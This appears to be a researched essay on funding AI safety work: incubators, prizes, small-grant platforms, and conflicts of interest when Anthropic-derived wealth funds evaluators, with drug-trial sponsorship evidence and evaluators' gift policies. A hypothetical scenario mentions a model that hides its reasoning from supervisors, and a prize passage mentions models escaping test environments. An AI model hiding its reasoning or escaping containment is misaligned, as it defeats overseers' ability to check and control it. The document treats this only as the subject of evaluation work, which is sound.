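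### Starting organisations that do not exist yet

EA Funds thinks the main shortage in AI safety is of organisations. There are many courses and fellowships for people who want to work on AI safety, but much less help for anyone who wants to start a group that could employ them. EA Funds believes a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot happens, and that open applications bring in projects no funder would have thought to ask for. It rarely plans to grant more than $300,000.

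Coefficient says in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that most of the work it would like to see has no significant project behind it, because promising applications don't arrive. Its staff therefore pick a missing project, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies, and try to recruit a founder for it. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and Muehlhauser's team had to close an open call for proposals to make time for it.

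In September 2026 Coefficient Giving added a public call for founders, Project Tailwind. It offers $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to $200 million or more to expand one. According to Coefficient's *Frequently Asked Questions*, individuals can get the smallest grants before they set up a legal entity, and founders may pay themselves competitive salaries. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind* also mentions talent scouts, a bounty for referring a successful founder, and pitch days.

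Coefficient would need 100 founding teams a year to commit $1 billion annually in grants of $10 million. The incubators that help new organisations start would have to grow several times over to keep up with the money. Halcyon Futures, one of the most active, has helped launch 30 organisations and companies in total, which have since raised $500 million. Catalyze Impact brought eleven young organisations through its London programme in the winter of 2024–25, and some of them found early funding through its network of donors. BlueDot runs a five-day incubator that offers up to $200,000 to teams with successful pitches.

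Prizes need fewer grantmakers, because the funder sets a goal and pays whoever reaches it. The best-known example is the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, which 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win. Google's later prize for landing on the moon ended without a winner. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for frontier developers that start inspecting one another for dangers such as a model escaping from its test environment. Inspections suit a prize because a judge can tell whether they took place, but much alignment research has no such test. Prizes also pay only at the end, which doesn't help a founder who needs a salary now.

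### The same few groups, or nobody

In the 2026 forum debate about Anthropic's money, people worried that new donors would all fund the same few well-known groups. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that the established funders are best suited to large grants and to people already in their networks, and that they overlook smaller projects. Manifund's regrantors don't always correct for this. According to Manifund, four of them gave a total of $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, one of the best-known groups in the field. One of the four said Lightcone tends to have more trouble getting money from the usual sources, which has been true since Good Ventures stopped funding it.

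The first round of grantmaking.ai, a platform for small and early projects, is the strongest evidence for this worry. It received 581 applications for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, but the money covered only 33, at about $30,000 each. Funding at least 58 others at the same size would have cost less than $2 million, under 0.2% of Coefficient's budget for the year. Large funders don't have time to read applications for $30,000, and the small platforms that do read them have little money. A large funder could fix much of this by giving the platforms a few million dollars.

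Defenders of concentrated funding answer that the known groups are often known because they do good work. Coefficient says it wants its strongest grantees to think bigger. According to KSL, Berger told an audience in July that there was "a great deal of room" for other funders and that he did not expect Coefficient to dominate. The new intermediaries help less than one might expect from their number, because the same people are involved in several of them. Habryka runs Lightcone Commons and was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, and Parikh advises the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates for Lightcone Commons.

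The other worry was that employees who find no good advice will leave their money in donor-advised funds. If all the shares given in August went into such funds, and the funds paid out at the 18% average found in account-level data, charities would get about $560 million in the first year. If AI safety received one-fifth of this, as the middle scenario assumes, it would get about $110 million, which the field could easily use. Slow payment would therefore give organisations some time to prepare, though they would forgo whatever they could have done with the money sooner.

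Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, one of the donor-advised fund companies that work with Anthropic, told the Associated Press that people in AI are "giving now". His company sells these accounts, so this is not strong evidence. Nick Allardice, the head of GiveDirectly, advises the newly rich to give away 10% of their net worth in the first year, according to the software company Dimagi, which interviewed him on its podcast. This target is a better safeguard than good intentions because donors can check after a year whether they have met it.

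### How GiveDirectly is preparing

GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households with no conditions attached. It expected to deliver $90 million in lump sums in 2025, about 70% of its work, which implies a total of roughly $130 million. GiveDirectly says it now plans to be able to use $5 billion a year by 2028.

Recipients need a mobile phone to receive money from GiveDirectly, so as part of its preparations for larger sums it has raised funds for a supply chain that can provide many more phones at about $15 each. It is also winding down complicated programmes that would be hard to run on a larger scale.

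People disagree about how much money even this simple product can absorb. GiveDirectly had earlier claimed on the EA Forum that it could already handle at least $5 billion a year, 30 times what it was delivering. A commenter on *What if the third wave is a puddle*, a 2026 forum essay, noted that GiveDirectly had never spent more than $250 million in a year and doubted that it could more than double its spending each year. At that pace it would take more than four years to reach $5 billion. A GiveDirectly representative replied that it could use about $1 billion in the next twelve months, but admitted that what it takes to spend money well on that scale is poorly understood.

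AI safety groups can copy GiveDirectly's method more easily than its numbers. GiveDirectly asked what would stop it from spending ten times as much, then paid to remove those obstacles before the money arrived. AI safety groups might do the same by training managers or building shared computing facilities. *Puddle* points out that global health has large programmes ready to expand, which is less true of younger fields. The Center for Global Development accordingly begins its advice to AI donors with organisations that already work on a large scale.

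In Fortune (2026), a technology entrepreneur and the head of a career-training charity described the idea that nonprofits lack the talent and speed to use the money as an "alarming misapprehension". They may be right about job training in America, where thousands of organisations already do this work.

### Growing without getting stuck

*Puddle* advises charities to plan for growth but to prefer decisions they can reverse. Its author fears that groups will hire for money that never comes and then have to lay people off, as happened after FTX collapsed. A group can reverse a short lease, a fixed-term contract or a one-off purchase of computing power fairly cheaply, but it can't easily reverse the hiring of forty permanent staff. One commenter, who runs a charity, said donors had asked him three times in six months whether he could take an extra $3 million to $5 million right away. He was most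 suspicious of organisations that suddenly propose activities they have never tried.

Reserves have to grow along with the budget. A research group that spends $4 million a year and keeps $2 million in reserve can run for six months without new income. If it triples its spending, the same reserve lasts two months, and it needs another $4 million to cover six months again. Many AI safety groups get around 80% of their income from Good Ventures, so the size of their reserves matters a great deal. A donor who wants a group to grow quickly could pay for the larger reserve as well as the new staff.

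Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and he expects midsize donors to matter more than people think. He has tried to approach Anthropic's employees slowly and gently because he expects many others to be calling them too. He also spends time on the advisers who help them plan their giving.

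Forum writers also urge groups to spend more on compliance, conflict-of-interest rules and checks on new hires' past behaviour. The Charity Commission's inquiry into conflicts of interest at Effective Ventures shows why. Individuals can also lose funding over their conduct. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation three days after announcing it because it objected to the researcher's public statements. It had already paid an advance, but the researcher did not get the rest.

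## Paying for checks on AI companies with wealth made in them

Suppose a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities gets 60% of its budget from Anthropic employees. It finds that a new Anthropic model can hide its reasoning from the people supervising it, and it has to decide how strongly to word the report. The staff know, without any donor mentioning it, that a harsh report could delay the release and lower the value of the donors' shares.

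In February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. The new version recommends that outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic check companies' safety claims. But Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, noted that Anthropic's employees could be "a major source of donations" to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing, Transformer reports. Think tanks that draft rules for AI companies, campaigners who want the companies to stop and journalists who cover them face the same potential conflict of interest.

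### How a gift could change the work

The simplest conflict of interest arises when the recipient owns the shares. An evaluator that keeps $10 million of Anthropic stock as its reserve loses $1 million if its report lowers the price by 10%. It can remove the conflict by selling the stock, as most donor-advised fund sponsors do anyway, but some charities have kept their Anthropic shares, including the two for whose shares Dario Amodei holds the voting rights.

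A group that owns no shares still depends on their price, because its donors hold them. In the middle scenario, Anthropic's founders and staff give AI safety about $1.2 billion a year, so a 10% fall in the price would cost the field around $120 million, and a group that gets 1% of the money would lose $1.2 million. That loss is probably too small and remote to make the group change the wording of a report. The bigger danger, which TNW describes, is that a crash in AI shares would shrink the budget for scrutiny just when the case for it became stronger.

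Donors also choose whom to fund. An engineer who thinks a pause in AI development is unrealistic will give to interpretability research rather than to a protest group. If thousands of colleagues do the same, the field changes even though every recipient is free to publish what it likes. No conflict-of-interest policy can detect this, because nobody has altered a finding.

Self-censorship is harder to see, even for the person doing it. Karnofsky gives a rare account of the pressure from inside a company in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop unilaterally. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but one of his reasons for changing the policy was to reduce that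 pressure. An outside evaluator who depended on Anthropic money would feel a weaker version of the same pressure.

Finally, the companies, grantmakers and evaluators hire from the same small group of people. A researcher who may want a job at Anthropic next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it, whoever employs them now. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate OpenAI's agents, competes with the AI companies for staff, as its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in a fundraising appeal.

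### The ties between funders, companies and evaluators

Karnofsky has worked on all three sides:

| Date | What he did |
|---|---|
| 2017 | As head of Open Philanthropy, took a seat on OpenAI's board when it gave OpenAI $30 million |
| 2021 | Left OpenAI's board, in the year Anthropic started under his wife, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario |
| 2023 | Worked with METR to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies |
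| 2024 | Left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, where he wrote about such policies |
| January 2025 | Joined Anthropic to work on its own policy, reporting to the co-founder Jared Kaplan |
| February 2026 | Published his defence of the rewritten policy, which drops the implied promise to pause unilaterally |

He has been open about much of this. In its explanation of the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were then both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. It also explained that it saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two best laboratories to work with, largely on the advice of its technical advisers. The grant may still have been a good idea, and anyone who read the disclosure could discount the reasoning to account for these ties.

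Later disclosures vary. METR's page *Holden Karnofsky*, from his time as an unpaid adviser there, mentions his marriage to Anthropic's president and his financial interest. Karnofsky said in an interview that he was "as conflict-of-interest-y as I can be" about Anthropic. But the company did not announce that it had hired him. His hiring became public through his LinkedIn profile and an article by Mathews and Goldman (2025), *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*.

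Other people have held similarly overlapping roles. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He later joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, most of whose members also govern the company. Jason Matheny, another of the trust's first trustees, was then running RAND, which Open Philanthropy funded.

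The personal ties between AI companies and the nonprofits that check them probably exist because very few people worked on AI safety ten years ago, and they lived and worked together. These ties are not evidence of a bad decision, but they mean that a nonprofit can refuse every dollar from a company and still depend on the goodwill of friends who work there.

### The critics

The fullest version of the criticism comes from inside effective altruism, in an essay posted on the EA Forum in March 2026. The movement persuaded its members that AI safety was a top priority, and some of them got rich working at AI companies. Their money now flows back, through advisers the movement created, to the groups that judge those companies. The essay grants that everyone involved may be sincere. Its test is whether a recipient could publish something that badly hurt its donors, even if it never has reason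 to. A commenter added that the selection starts earlier, because people who join Anthropic already believe in the company.

The essay also makes predictions that people can check by 2031. If the worry is justified, Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of AI safety funding, groups that call for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest, and METR will fall behind evaluators closer to Anthropic. If more than half of the money comes from outside the industry and the groups' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic, the essay was wrong.

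In the middle scenario, founders, staff and Tallinn give $1.8 billion a year from Anthropic shares, which is 41% of the field's total of about $4.35 billion. Adding the OpenAI Foundation brings the portion from AI company stock to 63%. Without Tallinn, Anthropic's portion falls to 28%. There is a good argument for leaving him out, because he funded the field long before Anthropic existed and still wants limits on AI companies even though he owns the shares.

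A narrower objection is that Anthropic's largest owners will mostly fund inoffensive research. It implies that they won't pay for efforts to pause AI. People who thought the company should stop would mostly not have joined it, so greed has little to do with this.

This is probably right about protest groups but may be too pessimistic about everything else. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A donor who takes that position seriously could fund ways of verifying a pause, such as the chip features that Tallinn's fund supports, without giving to PauseAI.

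Political opponents of AI safety groups suspect that the money has the opposite effect and promotes strict rules that favor large AI companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through a strategy "based on fear-mongering". Politico had reported two years earlier that Open Philanthropy was paying, through another nonprofit, for AI staff in congressional offices. The serious version of the argument is that strict rules cost a start-up far more, relative to its size, than they cost a giant. If a giant's shareholders fund both the think tanks that draft the rules and the evaluators that companies would have to use, lawmakers may hear from many groups that seem independent but have the same source of income.

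One camp expects Anthropic's money to make AI safety groups too soft, and the other expects it to pay for heavy regulation. Both could be right if the money supports rules strict enough to burden rivals but mild enough for Anthropic. The company's own proposals only partly fit that description. Anthropic (2026), in a statement on its donation to Public First Action, asks for civil penalties, independent evaluation and government power to block dangerous models, all of which would bind Anthropic too. It also asks for tighter export controls on chips and action against competitors who copy models by training on their outputs, which would protect its business.

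### Anthropic's own political money

Canelakes classes Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action as policy spending, not charity. The money comes from the company and is separate from what employees give.

Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* found that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using the first $20 million, given in February, to help elect candidates. News outlets had widely assumed the money would be used that way. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. Until then, Public First Action had looked like a match for Leading the Future, which claimed to have raised $125 million. The election groups allied with Public First Action had spent $3.48 million.

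The restriction has less effect than it appears to. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him. This may count as education because it does not tell anyone how to vote. If Anthropic pays for the education work, the group can also use other donors' money for elections, up to roughly half of the group's spending.

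Anthropic may not donate to candidates, but its employees can. Each can give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, and the campaign can spend the money on whatever it needs most, while outside groups have to work without coordinating with the campaign, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

### What the defenders answer

Berger told Smith that Anthropic's donors are a bunch of individuals whose choices nobody can predict. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the company will direct the money. But their giving may be more predictable than Berger suggests, because probably only a few hundred early employees will decide where about $51 billion goes, and they joined the same small company at about the same time and will consult the same few advisers.

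Defenders can also point out that the company does not control a gift to a donor-advised fund, and that once the sponsor sells the shares, the account's value no longer depends on their price. However, the donor still recommends the grants and usually still owns shares. The early employee who makes the largest matched gift keeps 50,000 shares and would lose $415,000 if a damaging report cut the listing price by 10%. But this person has just given away half of a fortune, which suggests that money is not their main concern.

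The best reply is that somebody has to pay. Berger argues that governments move too slowly, that companies shouldn't regulate themselves, and that Redwood "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. He also says that Coefficient doesn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. That claim holds up fairly well for the work on OpenAI's agents, since Redwood's money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, who had given up their personal interest in Anthropic. It will weaken as Coefficient raises more from Anthropic's staff. Coefficient could help its case by publishing every year how much of its AI safety money comes from people who own shares in AI companies.

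A shortage of money is also a weaker excuse than it was, because donors can divide the work. Anthropic's employees could pay for training, basic research and computing power, where a conflict of interest does little harm, and leave evaluators and critics to donors with no stake. Twenty groups that each needed as much as Redwood gets, about $35 million a year, would cost $700 million a year. The field already receives more than twice that, mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna. The other funders would have to move money towards evaluators and critics, including groups they have so far declined to support.

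### What drug trials show about sponsorship

Nobody has measured how donations affect AI safety research, but medicine has measured the effect of sponsorship many times. In 2017 Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues published an updated review for Cochrane, an organisation that assembles medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that compared studies of drugs or medical devices sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. For each outcome, they divided its frequency among the sponsored studies by its frequency among the others:

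| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The results favour the product | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 | 25 |
| The conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| The conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of the independent studies favour a product, about 64% of the sponsored ones will. The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, and did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). The difference therefore probably has another cause, such as the choice of comparison drug or dose, or the decision to publish. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues found that about nine in ten company-sponsored trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with one another favoured the sponsor's own drug, though the drugs could not all have been better than each other.

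Some of the effect may not be bias, since companies prefer to pay for trials of products they expect to work. Drug companies also pay for studies of their own products and often design those studies, so the closest equivalent in AI is a developer hiring an evaluator. An employee's gift to an evaluator's general budget is much less direct and probably has a smaller effect.

But drug research has protections that AI testing mostly lacks. Companies have to register many trials in advance, regulators can see the data, and other teams can repeat the study. An AI evaluator chooses the tests, decides how hard to push the model and judges what counts as alarming, and the developer may replace the model within months. The finding about conclusions probably carries over best, which is a reason to read the results as well as the summary when the evaluator has a conflict of interest.

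Researchers could do the same count for AI by sorting published evaluations by who paid for them and whether they found a serious problem. To detect a difference as large as the one in medicine (50% against 64%) with reasonable confidence, they would need about 200 evaluations in each funding group.

### What recipients refuse

Some groups have written rules about this money, and the rules differ a lot:

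| Group | Money from AI companies | Personal gifts from their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but uses free access to models | None from employees of frontier developers |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees for tests; no grants or investments from companies it evaluates | Not in its published summary |
| FAR.AI | Up to 10% of its revenue | No published policy |
| Epoch AI | Accepts it | Not known |
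| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | None from frontier developers | None |
| AI Now Institute | None from any corporate donor | Not known |

Transformer, which Tarbell publishes, is the source for the entries on Epoch AI and Tarbell and for FAR.AI's lack of a policy on staff gifts. The entry for AI Now, a policy group critical of the industry, comes from Longterm Wiki's *AI Now Institute*. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety and MIRI also had no published policy on gifts from developers' staff.

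METR has tightened its rule on gifts from AI company employees as such gifts have become more likely. Barnes once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees if they made up less than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers. By March 2026 METR was refusing money from company executives and from people it worked with on major risk decisions, and said that it was stricter in practice. It now accepts nothing given "by or at the direction of" a frontier developer's employees.

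Even this rule has gaps. It covers employees but not investors, and METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor owns about 1% of Anthropic. An Anthropic employee who pays into one of Longview's pooled funds does not direct Longview's grant to METR, so the rule's public wording seems to allow that grant. METR also depends on the companies for access to their models, and a developer that disliked a report could withdraw that access. METR says it discloses in its reports any conflicts it can't remove, which is about the best an evaluator can do when the company being tested owns the product.

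Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge the AI companies they evaluate. This spares donors from subsidising rich companies. According to Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), its pay never depends on the outcome of a test, and anyone with a financial interest in a company takes no part in evaluating it. But a company unhappy with its evaluation can hire a different evaluator next time, a weakness also found in financial auditing.

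FAR.AI's cap also counts money from charities acting on a developer's behalf, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. On revenue of $30 million, the cap would be $3 million. If gifts from Anthropic's staff then doubled FAR.AI's revenue, it could take $6 million from the companies under the cap. FAR.AI has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish, but confidentiality agreements often prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models.

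Limiting the total given by each company's staff and shareholders together, and publishing the figure, would close most of these gaps. The limit would be hard to apply, though, because donor-advised funds can hide who gave.

### Pooled and public money

A pooled fund separates donors from the choice of recipients. The clearest example in AI is the large developers' research fund. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI paid into it along with several philanthropists, and an independent organisation, Meridian Prime, administers it. No single company can reward or punish a grantee, but the companies can still influence the fund as a whole because they can stop contributing. The fund also amounts to less than 1% of the funding the field expects in 2026, and its last call for proposals closed in January 2025.

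Governments don't need the companies' goodwill in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute supports METR, and the European AI Office provides a small part of METR's income by paying it for technical help. But Berger told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep staff, and public funding depends on politics. In 2025 the American government renamed its AI Safety Institute, dropping the word "safety".

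The philosopher Leif Wenar told Transformer that donors from the industry will find it hard to resist competitive pressure without some way to hold the whole industry accountable. One way would be a compulsory levy on developers, which a public body would collect and distribute. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year, so a 0.1% levy on Anthropic alone would raise $67 million, nearly twice what Redwood gets. The companies could not choose the recipients or withdraw the money when they disliked a report, but they could still lobby the public body. Industry fees pay for nearly half the budget of the US Food and Drug Administration, and its critics have long complained that this makes it too friendly to drug companies.
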